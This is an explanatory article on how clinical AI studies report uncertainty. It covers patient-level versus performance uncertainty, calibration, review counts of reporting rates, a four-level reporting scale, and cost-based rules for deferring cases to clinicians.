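# Uncertainty Reporting in Clinical AI Studies

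## What uncertainty means in a clinical prediction

Uncertainty reporting in studies of clinical artificial intelligence (AI) means stating how far a clinician can trust a system's output for a particular patient, as well as how accurate the system is on average. Most of these systems are prediction models, which use facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to estimate whether the patient has a disease or how likely some later event is. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year, and most give one best guess per patient without showing how uncertain it is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that this should change.

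A model's prediction can take several forms. Some models give a label, such as "high risk", based on a cut-off that somebody chose. A patient just over the cut-off gets the same label as a patient far beyond it. Others give a score, which ranks patients but need not mean anything on its own. A score of 7 out of 10, for example, is not a 70% chance. A probability is more useful, because a clinician can weigh it against the harms and benefits of treating. Language models write free text, which often contains no number and reads just as fluently when it is wrong. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a model validated on skin images that interprets pathology slides in the same expert tone. Nothing in the text would warn a clinician that nobody had tested the model on slides.

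### A 31% risk of sleep apnoea

In obstructive sleep apnoea the throat repeatedly closes during sleep and breathing stops or becomes shallow. Huo, Quan and colleagues (2022), in *BASH-GN*, built a six-question screening tool for it. Take a 54-year-old woman with high blood pressure, a body mass index of 37 and a neck of 24 cm, who snores as loudly as people talk (the case comes from a review of 130 deployed decision support tools). BASH-GN first sorts people into two groups by their number of risk factors, then applies a separate logistic regression to each group. For this woman the published weights give

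−6.772 + 0.169 + (0.063 × 37) + (0.026 × 54) + (0.071 × 24) + 0.371 ≈ −0.79

where the terms after the constant stand for blood pressure, body mass index, age, neck and snoring. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^0.79) ≈ 0.31. The tool shows 31% and the words "low risk", because its cut-off is 42.7%. Huo and colleagues picked that cut-off to balance the share of ill people the tool catches against the share of healthy people it clears. It contains no judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is.

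Suppose that a clinic starts treatment at a predicted risk of 20%. (This is a simplification, since the tool is meant to select people for a sleep study.) That threshold means the clinic is willing to treat four people without the disease in order to treat one who has it. The woman's predicted risk is 31%, so she qualifies. If the plausible range for her risk is 29 to 33%, every value in it is above the threshold, and the range supports treating her. If the range is 5 to 70%, it includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the model can't determine whether she should be treated.

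If the clinic has to decide today whether to treat, and 31% is the best estimate after accounting for all the uncertainty, the width of the range doesn't change the decision, because 31% is above the 20% threshold. But clinicians usually have other options. Here the clinic can order an overnight sleep study, and a range of 5 to 70% is a good reason to order one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same qualification in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where they say that the source of the uncertainty matters to someone who can refuse or wait, even if it may not matter to someone who is forced to decide. Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the plausible range, weighted by likelihood, falls on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% might justify further tests.

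Whether an uncertainty interval is too wide depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably skip the biopsy if he is 85 and has several other illnesses, but if he is 40 and healthy, he might find the upper limit of 10% alarming and ask for more information.

BASH-GN shows no interval, so the woman's clinician cannot tell which situation she is in. There is some reason to suspect the worse one, because her neck circumference is more than three standard deviations below the training average (38 cm, with a standard deviation of 4.3 cm), and models generally have less data on people with rare combinations of features. If her neck were average, the same equation would produce about 55% and the label "high risk".

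The 31% means that about 31 in 100 people with her answers would have 15 or more breathing events per hour of sleep, which is what Huo and colleagues trained the model to predict. It is not the share of nights on which she has apnoea, or the share of the night. It also isn't her chance of having any sleep apnoea, because the developers counted mild cases (5 to 15 events an hour) as low risk.

The risk of 31 in 100 depends on which group of people it is calculated from. The training data came from a general cohort aged 40 and over, whose sleep was recorded between 1995 and 1998. A woman referred to a sleep clinic belongs to a different group, in which her risk may be higher. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) call this the reference class problem in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Every patient belongs to endlessly many groups, each with its own rate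 of disease, and a "personal" risk is always the rate in a group the modeller chose.

### Doubt about the patient and doubt about the study

The sleep apnoea example contains two kinds of uncertainty that studies tend to conflate. The 31% is the probability that the patient has the disease. The range around it shows how uncertain that probability is, and this is patient-level uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from too little data to be confident in the figure. Some clinical tools report both the probability and its range. CRASH, which estimates outcomes after a head injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%.

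Performance uncertainty, by contrast, is doubt about how accurate the model is on average. Huo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.81. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Testing the same model on ten times as many people would narrow the confidence interval, but it would make the woman's 31% no more or less certain.

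Barreñada and colleagues measured how much the two can differ. They estimated the risk of cancer for each of 100 women with ovarian tumours using thousands of models, all with the same six predictors. In one set of runs, they changed only the random sample of training patients. In another, they also changed the modelling method (33 versions), the way of measuring tumours and handling missing values (6 versions) and the hospital that supplied the training data (3 hospitals). With 100 random samples for each combination, that made 59,400 models. For the larger training sets, they used synthetic patients modelled on real ones. The spread in the table is the width of the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman. The last column gives the average share of models whose estimates fell on the minority side of a 10% threshold for surgery.

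| What changed between models | Training patients | Mean AUROC | Average spread of one woman's risk | Models against the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 22 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurement, hospital | 400 | 0.92 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, method, measurement, hospital | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 points | 11% |

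The average AUROC barely changes, while individual risk estimates vary widely. The 59,400 models include some that no one would deploy, which may exaggerate the variation. Even with 10,000 training patients, single models had AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98, and some had no clinical usefulness. But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six predictors, as real research teams do, and they think their figures are more likely to understate the variation than overstate it.

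The comparison is also a reason to be wary of narrow intervals. A conventional confidence interval for a patient's risk covers only the uncertainty in the upper half of the table, which comes from having a finite sample. An interval of 29 to 33% could be correct in that sense, and another competent team at another hospital could still have built a model that gives the same woman a risk of 15%. Even so, Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve outcomes across a population when its individual estimates are unreliable, and that two equally useful models can disagree about the same patient.

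### Accept the risk, or find out more

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds, which call for different responses from clinicians. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has, because similar patients have different outcomes. Hekler and Buettner recommend accepting this risk and planning for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better information could reduce it. For this kind, they recommend gathering more data, asking an expert, or not automating the decision. They observe that most clinical AI systems merge the two kinds into a single confidence score. Clinicians may then mistake a gap in the training data for a medically difficult case.

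For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.214 at 31%. If the evidence shows that the woman's risk is exactly 31%, all of that variance is aleatoric. If the evidence instead fits a risk of 5% and a risk of 57% equally well, the average is still 31%, so the tool would show the same figure. The total variance is also still 0.214, but only 0.146 of it is chance in the outcome. The other 0.068 is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which of the two risks is hers.

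The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features are recorded. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance in the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded features x, and counts everything else as epistemic. In BASH-GN, the features are six answers. Even with millions of training patients, people with identical answers would differ in whether they have apnoea, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric for this questionnaire. A night of polysomnography, which would record the woman's breathing while she sleeps, would remove most of this supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

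"Get more data" can mean two things. A developer can collect data from more training patients, which reduces epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. A clinician can take another measurement of this patient, which may remove uncertainty that the model's designers had attributed to chance. Design rules can miss this difference. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes a framework, so far conceptual, that ties kinds of uncertainty to actions. If epistemic uncertainty is high and some of the model's inputs are missing, the system requests them. If aleatoric uncertainty is high, no inputs are missing and the model's explanation of its output is stable, the system advises the clinician to accept the variability and discourages further testing. Applied literally to the woman with six complete answers, the second rule would discourage the sleep study, because a sleep study is not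 one of the model's inputs and so does not count as missing. A study that reports either kind of uncertainty therefore has to specify the model and the inputs it is relative to.

### Calibration, abstention, deferral and sequential decisions

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the event. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model that was miscalibrated in new data, where the actual recurrence rate among women given a 20% risk was probably between 25% and 45%. An interval around a miscalibrated estimate is little help because it describes uncertainty about the wrong number. Calibration alone also guarantees little about any one patient. In the first BASH-GN test set, 45% of people had moderate or severe apnoea, so a model that gave everyone a 45% risk would be perfectly calibrated there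 but couldn't distinguish people with the condition from those without it.

Abstention means giving no answer. Barreñada and colleagues mention one possible rule, withholding a prediction unless it rests on the equivalent of at least ten similar patients. Computer scientists use the term selective prediction when a system answers only the cases in which it is confident enough. The fraction of cases it answers is the answered share. Many papers call this fraction coverage, which can be confusing because statisticians use the same word for how often an interval contains the truth.

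Deferral goes further than abstention by passing the case to a clinician. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* gives an example from sleep medicine, in which an algorithm classifies a recording stretch by stretch and a clinician steps in on the stretches it flags as uncertain. The distinction matters in practice because after an abstention somebody still has to notice that the patient has no answer.

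A sequential decision is one of a series about the same patient, where each choice changes what can happen next. The woman's care could start with a questionnaire, followed by a sleep study, treatment, and a follow-up visit. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state of the patient. Zikos and colleagues describe how diagnostic uncertainty left unresolved early on makes it harder to choose a treatment later.

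## Checking how often studies report uncertainty

Reviewers' estimates of how many clinical AI studies address uncertainty range from 0.3% to 69%, mostly because the reviewers looked for different things. Some looked for a test of whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Others accepted any probability on a screen, a confidence interval around an average score, or a phrase in an abstract. Few counted statements of how far to trust the output for one patient, which is what a clinician needs most. Where the published counts allow an estimate, around 5% of studies or fewer include such a statement.

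### Language models

The largest count for language models comes from a systematic review in JAMA (January 2025). The reviewers sorted 519 evaluations of language models in health care by what they measured. Accuracy was measured in 95.4% of them, and calibration or uncertainty in 1.2% (about six studies), according to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine.

The reviewers assigned these labels mainly from titles and abstracts. GPT-4 and at least one person labelled each study, and people made the final choice, checking the methods section when the labels disagreed. Abstracts tend to lead with accuracy, so the reviewers could easily have missed a calibration analysis reported late in the results, and the 1.2% figure is probably too low. The figure is also old for this field, because the search ended in February 2024.

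A review of full papers gives some evidence of how many calibration studies reviewers miss by reading only abstracts. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same categories for 187 evaluations in eye care, from a search that ran to November 2024. Two people independently extracted the data from the full papers. They found calibration or uncertainty in five studies (2.7%) and accuracy in 176 (94.1%). One specialty isn't enough to be sure, but if reading only abstracts missed many calibration studies, the full-text review should have found more than five. The difference between the two reviews could easily be chance because the numbers are so small. Rough 95% intervals are 0.5% to 2.5% for the JAMA figure and 1.1% to 6.1% for the ophthalmology figure.

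Both counts use fairly strict criteria. Zhang and colleagues define the category as agreement between a model's predicted confidence and its actual correctness. Reporting a confidence interval around the model's average accuracy doesn't qualify. A study of a chatbot that expresses doubt qualifies only if somebody checked whether the chatbot was wrong more often when it expressed doubt.

Studies can meet this standard without using real patients, because the "cases" are often exam questions. Only 5% of the 519 evaluations used real patient data, as did 45 of the 187 in ophthalmology. Neither group of reviewers reports how many studies both used real patient data and measured calibration. The share that checked a language model's confidence on actual patients is therefore at most 1.2% of the 519 evaluations and 2.7% of those in ophthalmology, and it could be zero.

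### Deployed decision support tools

The review of 130 deployed decision support tools, which supplied the sleep apnoea example, found a much higher rate, with 90 tools (69%) expressing some uncertainty. The reviewers searched for papers up to the end of March 2024 and included a tool if clinicians used it, if it had been validated in practice, or if its developers had made it publicly accessible.

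However, 68 of those 90 did so with a bare probability, such as "risk of 70%". Whether this counts as reporting uncertainty depends on the definition. Like the 31% in the sleep apnoea example, it is the tool's prediction, given without a range. If a bare probability doesn't count, 22 tools are left, and some of those only present the probability in another form, such as 30 people in 1,000 or a grid of coloured icons.

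The reviewers cite six tools, or 4.6% of the 130, that gave confidence intervals, four around a probability and two around a score. Six is a minimum, because the reviewers give them as examples and report no total. At least one other tool coloured its output according to the likely size of the error, which also gives clinicians some information about the individual patient. The share of tools that reported patient-level uncertainty is therefore far below 69% and probably slightly above 4.6%.

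These tools may also report uncertainty more often than the average clinical AI study. The reviewers chose deployed tools on the assumption that their developers had at least considered how to present the output to users. Most published models are never deployed, so the share that report uncertainty is likely to be lower across the whole literature.

Only one of the 130 tools came with a test of how its uncertainty output affected decisions. That tool could output "unsure", and its developers checked whether this reduced the number of false negatives, meaning ill patients whom the tool classified as healthy.

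### Confidence intervals for average performance

Performance uncertainty is much easier to report than patient-level uncertainty, since a standard formula or resampling the test set is enough, but many studies still omit it. *Radiomics Using Fused PET and CT Data for Prognostic and Diagnostic Modeling* (Al Mopti, Alqahtani and Alshehri, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of head and neck cancer. Radiomics turns scans into numerical features such as texture and shape, and the models in these studies combined features from PET, which shows metabolic activity, and CT, which shows structure. The reviewers took one main performance estimate from each study and looked for a standard error or confidence interval. They found a usable one in 26 studies and could derive one in 3 more. The other 71 gave only a single number. Largely for that reason, only 25 of the 100 studies could contribute to any combined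 estimate.

The figure of 71 may be slightly too high, because the reviewers' rules were strict. They reconstructed missing standard errors for the AUROC but not for the concordance index, a similar measure for survival models. A bigger problem is that the studies are not independent. Sixty-six of them drew on one family of public datasets, which includes the data for a competition called HECKTOR, so the result may partly reflect the habits of one research community.

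Surgical AI has a similar gap. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, examined 46 papers on surgical video and found that 39.1% reported no variability or uncertainty. Of the other 28, only one gave confidence intervals and only one gave prediction intervals. Uncertainty reporting therefore looks far more common in a field when any measure of spread counts than when only intervals do. Some of the reported spread may also be too small, because frames from the same operation resemble each other, and Reinke and colleagues showed in experiments that ignoring this similarity can understate the uncertainty.

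*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies seeking regulatory approval to submit confidence intervals with their performance estimates. It also warns that some methods of calculating these intervals are unreliable, so the number of papers that report intervals is an upper limit on the number that report correct ones.

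A missing interval can change how a reader should take the main result. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, examined 177 studies of models that combine several data sources, such as a scan and a patient's clinical record. Among the newer studies, the median test set had 150 patients, and the median gain in AUROC over the best simpler model was 0.046. Suppose that adding a scan raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.846 in 150 patients, half of whom have the disease. The Hanley–McNeil formula, which Al Mopti and colleagues also used, gives standard errors of about 0.036 and 0.032. The two estimates come from the same patients, so they are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the gain is

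√(0.036² + 0.032² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.036 × 0.032) ≈ 0.034

and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.02 to 0.11. The scan might add a great deal, or nothing. A stronger correlation would narrow the interval, but even at 0.75 it would still just include zero. Feng found an uncertainty estimate for the gain in 46.9% of the older studies and an estimated 41.2% of the newer ones. In the rest, a reader has no direct way to tell a real gain of this size from chance.

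Under Feng's definition, a study qualified if it reported either an interval or a paired significance test for the difference between two models. Studies that gave only separate intervals for each model did not qualify, so the figures probably understate how many of these studies report some kind of performance uncertainty.

### Counts that depend on search terms

The lowest figure, 0.3%, comes from a keyword search. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) used Scopus to find 6,459 machine learning papers published in nine leading medical informatics journals between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 17 had "uncertainty quantification", "uncertainty management" or "uncertainty evaluation" in the title, abstract or keywords. None of the 234 papers from Lancet Digital Health did, although 51 mentioned external validation (testing a model on data from outside the setting it came from).

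This count depends on the wording of abstracts, so a paper could report a confidence interval for every patient and still be missing from the 17. Marconi and Cabitza acknowledge that they missed papers on conformal prediction and cautious classification. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed average rate. Cautious classification lets a model decline to give a definite label.

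They describe one of the missed papers in their own text. It covers a sepsis algorithm that indicates when its predictions are uncertain and that its developers validated with data from different hospitals. Yet they report finding only one paper that combined external validation with uncertainty quantification, and that paper is about atrial fibrillation. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since they did not exclude reviews or editorials, but these are unlikely to come close to offsetting the missing papers. The 0.3% therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of how many studies report uncertainty.

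*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 deep learning articles found by searching for mentions of uncertainty, confidence or conformal prediction. All 30 deal with uncertainty because the search selected for it, so the review can't show how common such work was.

The review by Loftus and colleagues is still useful as history. Twenty-four of its 30 studies were about imaging, and five of the other six were about chemical compounds, a long way from patients. The most common method was Monte Carlo dropout, in which a neural network makes the same prediction many times with random parts switched off, and the spread of the answers measures uncertainty. Loftus and colleagues noted that researchers rarely used these measures to help patients or clinicians decide whether to trust a model.

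### Reviews that did not record uncertainty

Several recent reviews contain no count because the reviewers never collected the information. It would be a mistake to read these as zeros.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 evaluations into categories from Japanese guidelines on AI for business. Calibration and uncertainty are not among the categories, so the review either counted measurements of them under another heading or left them out. It found that 57.9% of studies assessed accuracy, whereas the JAMA reviewers and Zhang and colleagues found about 95%. Differences in which studies the reviews included may explain part of the gap, and differences in how they categorized the studies probably explain much of the rest. Matsuoka and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to help with the sorting and checked the results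 for internal consistency, without additional human raters.

Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, searched up to April 2026 and included 78 studies. They write that only a minority reported calibration but give no number, and their list of extracted items has no entry for uncertainty. Other reviews are just as vague. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, from September 2026, calls the reporting of calibration inconsistent. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies and notes that most lacked a calibration assessment. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, describes calibration as inconsistently reported and often insufficient. These findings are consistent with the counts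 above but don't make them more precise.

No one has counted how many studies of agents, AI systems that take several steps towards a goal, report uncertainty. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies, most of them from 2025. They recorded the type of agent, the setting and the kind of outcome, but not uncertainty, abstention or deferral. The number is probably not zero, because they describe two systems with related features. BiomedKAI has a fallback mechanism that takes uncertainty into account when it routes a question, and MEDIC, which writes directions for taking medicines, halts a suggestion when the details conflict. Njei and colleagues also found that the studies rarely addressed safety outcomes. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, cite a review of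 nine studies of agents in neuroradiology, none of which included a safety assessment.

The same is true of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) covers 46 studies from 2014 to 2024. Its reviewers extracted study characteristics, algorithms, specialties and outcomes, but list no item for uncertainty. The missing data matter because these systems recommend treatments and doses over time, so an overconfident early recommendation can affect every later decision.

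### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these figures into one headline number, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Count | Likely error, as a count of that thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA review of language models | Calibration or uncertainty measured | 1.2% of 519 | Too low, because labels came mainly from abstracts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same category, full papers | 5 of 187 | Small, but one specialty only |
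| Deployed decision support tools | Any expression of uncertainty | 90 of 130 | Small, but far too high for patient-level uncertainty |
| Deployed decision support tools | Confidence interval for a patient | 6 of 130 | Too low, because the six are cited examples |
| Al Mopti and colleagues | Recoverable precision of average performance | 29 of 100 | Slightly too low, because of strict rules |
| Reinke and colleagues | Any variability or uncertainty | 28 of 46 | Too high, if the reader wants intervals |
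| Feng, newer studies | Uncertainty of the gain between two models | 41.2% (estimate) | Too low for performance uncertainty in general |
| Marconi and Cabitza | Three phrases in title, abstract or keywords | 17 of 6,459 | Far too low for actual reporting |

Combining the counts does not give a meaningful rate. Four of them are about 6 of 519, 90 of 130, 29 of 100 and 17 of 6,459. Adding these up gives 142 of 7,208, or 2%, which is low because nine-tenths of the total comes from a keyword search. Averaging the four percentages gives 25%, which is high because one group of reviewers counted bare probabilities as uncertainty reporting.

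Statistical methods for combining studies wouldn't fix this. They can allow the true rate to differ between fields, but every review must still estimate the same kind of rate. Some papers probably also appear in more than one review. For example, ophthalmology was among the more common specialties in the JAMA review, whose search period overlaps with that of Zhang and colleagues.

Researchers who need a figure for a paper's introduction should pick the count that covers systems most like their own and state what was counted. For example, they could defend writing "About 1% of language model evaluations up to early 2024 measured calibration or uncertainty", but not "Only 1% of clinical AI studies report uncertainty".

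### Whether newer studies do better

The best evidence on how often clinical AI studies report uncertainty comes from Feng, who applied the same definitions to older and newer studies. The older group is 81 studies from a systematic review whose search ended in January 2025. The newer group is a random sample of PubMed records from then until September 2026, which yielded 96 eligible studies, weighted to represent all 926 records in the search. A second reviewer recoded a fifth of the studies without seeing the first set of codes and agreed on 88.6% to 100% of the evidence items.

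The share of studies with an uncertainty estimate for the gain went from 46.9% to an estimated 41.2%, and the share that assessed calibration went from 16.0% to an estimated 26.5%. Feng detected no change in either, but this is only weak evidence that calibration reporting did not improve. On a related measure, whether a study analysed how useful its model was for decisions, Feng estimated a rise of 14.2 percentage points with an interval from 2.9 to 25.5, or about 11 points either way. The 10.5-point rise in calibration is therefore close to the smallest change that samples of this size could distinguish from chance. Calibration reporting may well have improved, but there is no sign that reporting of performance uncertainty has.

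Reporting seems to depend on local custom as well as time. Of the 13 studies in Feng's set whose titles named a radiomics model or a nomogram (a chart for working out a patient's risk by hand), 62% reported calibration, compared with 20% of the others. The sample is small, and Al Mopti and colleagues found that missing calibration was a recurring fault in radiomics for head and neck cancer. Still, the difference suggests that reporting can become routine once a group of researchers expects it.

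Feng did not count ranges or confidence signals for individual patients, so the comparison can't show whether patient-level reporting has improved. None of the 177 studies, old or new, evaluated its model prospectively, by generating predictions for new patients as they came in.

The latest of these counts for language models stops in November 2024, so it misses two years of very rapid change in the models. The slight rise from 1.2% to 2.7% is not evidence of a trend, because the reviewers used different methods and looked at different specialties. A practice can spread quickly. Of the 239 papers in Marconi and Cabitza's search that mentioned external validation, 232 came from the last five years, although part of that is growth in the number of machine learning papers. They give no breakdown by year for uncertainty.

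### A four-level scale for any paper

Most of the confusion in these counts comes from treating "reports uncertainty" as a yes-or-no question. A four-level scale separates uncertainty about the study from uncertainty about the patient.

| Level | What the paper contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Average performance as a single number, and no sign of how sure the system is in any one case | "Accuracy was 87%" |
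| 1. Performance only | An interval or standard error around average performance | BASH-GN, with an interval for its AUROC and a bare probability for the patient |
| 2. Patient-level reported | A range, a set of possible answers, a confidence score or an "unsure" output for each patient | CRASH, with an interval around each patient's risk |
| 3. Patient-level tested in use | Measurements of what people decided, or how patients fared, when they had the uncertainty signal | A trial in which half the clinicians see the interval and half do not |

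Reviewers should assign the level from the full paper, its supplement and, where possible, a screenshot of what the user sees. Abstracts are not enough, for the reasons above. The screenshot matters because developers can calculate an interval for the paper but leave it out of the tool. Reviewers should then note that the study is at level 2 but the tool is not.

Probabilities reported on their own are the hardest to classify, because the same model and calculation can produce both "a 70% risk of melanoma" and "melanoma, with 70% confidence." Reviewers can classify them by how the study uses the number. A probability raises the paper to level 2 if the study uses it to judge how far to trust the prediction, for example by sending every case between 40% and 60% to a dermatologist, but not if it is only the predicted risk.

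Calibration needs a separate note, such as "level 1, calibration checked", because a paper at any level may or may not check it. Papers at level 2 or 3 also need a note on whether they report performance intervals, since some studies give every patient a confidence score but report average accuracy with no interval, and readers couldn't tell this from the level alone.

Level 3 requires somebody to have acted on the signal. A study that checks on stored data whether the uncertain cases contain most of the errors is valuable but remains at level 2, because nobody has used the signal to make a decision. Simulated cases can count if real clinicians made the decisions, though the reviewer should record that the patients were not real.

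By these rules, at least six of the 130 deployed tools reach level 2. The tool that could answer "unsure" also reaches level 2, and it is the only one that might reach level 3, the top of the scale. Its developers counted false negatives, which shows whether the tool made fewer dangerous errors when it could decline to answer. If they didn't also record what clinicians did with the patients it was unsure about, it stays at level 2 and none of the 130 tools reaches level 3.

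## Why handing cases to a clinician requires an uncertainty signal

A clinician who has time to check only some of an AI system's cases needs a way to choose which ones. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, were early to argue that the system should help by answering "I don't know" when it is uncertain, so that a person can take over or collect more data. They noted that four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, quote a Belgian radiologist with a similar complaint: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

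The basic argument is sound but needs two corrections. The decision to hand over a case should depend on the clinician's chance of being wrong as well as the system's. The information that triggers a hand-over can also come from outside the system.

### 1,000 patients and time for 200 reviews

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Clinicians have time to review 200 cases, and for now assume that they correct every error they see. If they pick cases at random, they will find about 20 errors (usually between 12 and 28). The other 80 or so will be among the 800 unreviewed cases, where the error rate is still about 10%.

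Now suppose the system attaches a confidence score to each answer, and clinicians review the 200 answers with the lowest scores. If those include 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain among the other 800 patients, a rate of 5%. The model's accuracy and the clinicians' workload are unchanged. A hospital can't tell from a paper that reports 90% accuracy, even with a narrow confidence interval, which of these two situations it would be in.

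Random review fails because a case's chance of selection has nothing to do with whether the system's answer is wrong. Choosing by arrival time or surname would fail for the same reason. To do better, clinicians need information before the review about which answers are more likely to be wrong. They don't need it if they can review every case, but then the system saves them no reviewing time.

A bad signal can also do worse than chance. If the system is most confident when it is wrong, the 200 least confident cases might contain only 5 errors, and the error rate among the other 800 would rise to about 12%.

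### When a review is worth its cost

The example fixed the number of reviews at 200. A clinic that can choose the number has to decide when a review is worth the time. Chow gave the standard answer for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) summarises Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss assigned to rejecting the case.

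Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each rejection. The loss from handing a case to a clinician has two parts, the clinician's time and the chance that the clinician gets it wrong. Let p be the model's chance of being wrong about a particular patient. Suppose an error has a loss of 50, a review has a loss of 2, and the clinician errs 5% of the time. Both losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

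Expected cost if the model answers: 50p

Expected cost if the clinician answers: 2 + (0.05 × 50) = 4.5

Deferral is cheaper when 50p is more than 4.5, so the clinic should defer when p is above 9%. In general, the threshold is the clinician's error rate plus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, here 5% + 4%. It would be 4% with a perfect clinician, which is Chow's original rule, and 24% with a clinician who gets 20% of such cases wrong. If an error cost 500 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 5.4%, but no error cost could bring it below the clinician's 5% error rate.

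The same costs can be applied to the 1,000 patients, now with a clinician who makes mistakes.

| Cases reviewed | Model errors left | Clinician errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 200 at random | 80 | 10 | 4,900 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 200 chosen by the signal | 40 | 10 | 2,900 |

Without an uncertainty signal, the clinic has to treat every patient as having the same 10% chance of a wrong answer. This is just above the 9% threshold for review, so the best option is to review everyone, and the AI contributes nothing. The signal splits the patients into 200 with a 30% error rate and 800 with a 5% error rate. Only the first group is above the threshold, so the clinic can stop reviewing the other 800.

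The last row assumes that the clinician errs on only 5% of the cases that are hard for the model, but some cases are hard for everyone. If the clinician gets 30% of the 200 deferred cases wrong, the total cost rises to 5,400, which is more than the cost of having no review. The break-even point is an error rate of 26%. To justify deferral, a study therefore has to measure clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases, because their average accuracy could be very misleading.

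Chow's rule also requires a more accurate signal than a fixed budget does. The clinic can fill 200 review slots by ranking the cases correctly, but it needs correct probabilities to apply a 9% threshold. If a model estimates a 4% chance of error for a group of patients but is wrong for 12% of them, none of them will reach a clinician, although all of them should. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the same point about pattern recognition in general: when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for each class can do better.

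*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey by Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), describes three ways to set up the problem. A study can fix the share of cases the model answers and minimise errors, as the 200-review example does with a share of 80%. It can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible. Or it can assign a penalty to abstention, as Chow did. Researchers should state which one they chose, since a threshold tuned for one clinic's staffing may be wrong for another's.

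Chow's rule also helps to show which uncertainty matters for deferral. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart disease model on resampled data. For one patient, the average predicted risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points between versions. For another, the average was 65% and the standard deviation was 15.3 points. They suggest flagging the second patient for more information because the estimate is less stable. But suppose the model has to answer "disease" or "no disease", and the averages are well calibrated. It would answer "disease" for both patients, with a 45% chance of being wrong about the first and a 35% chance of being wrong about the second. If there were time for only one review and the clinician were equally good at both cases, Chow's rule would favour reviewing the first patient, whose estimate is more stable. A wide spread is a reason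 to look for more information, but an answer can have a high chance of being wrong even when the spread is narrow.

### Modelling the clinician as well as the patient

The 9% threshold used a single error rate for the clinician, but clinicians are better at some cases than others. Computer scientists have developed a family of methods, called learning to defer, meant to account for this variation.

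*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with an example from dermatology. A model that detects melanoma is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the deferral rule is based only on the model's uncertainty, it will send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

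Madras and colleagues train a model's predictions and its deferral rule together to reduce the total loss. Each training case adds the model's loss if the model answers, or the decision-maker's loss if it defers. They proved that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for each rejection, is a special case of their method in which the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

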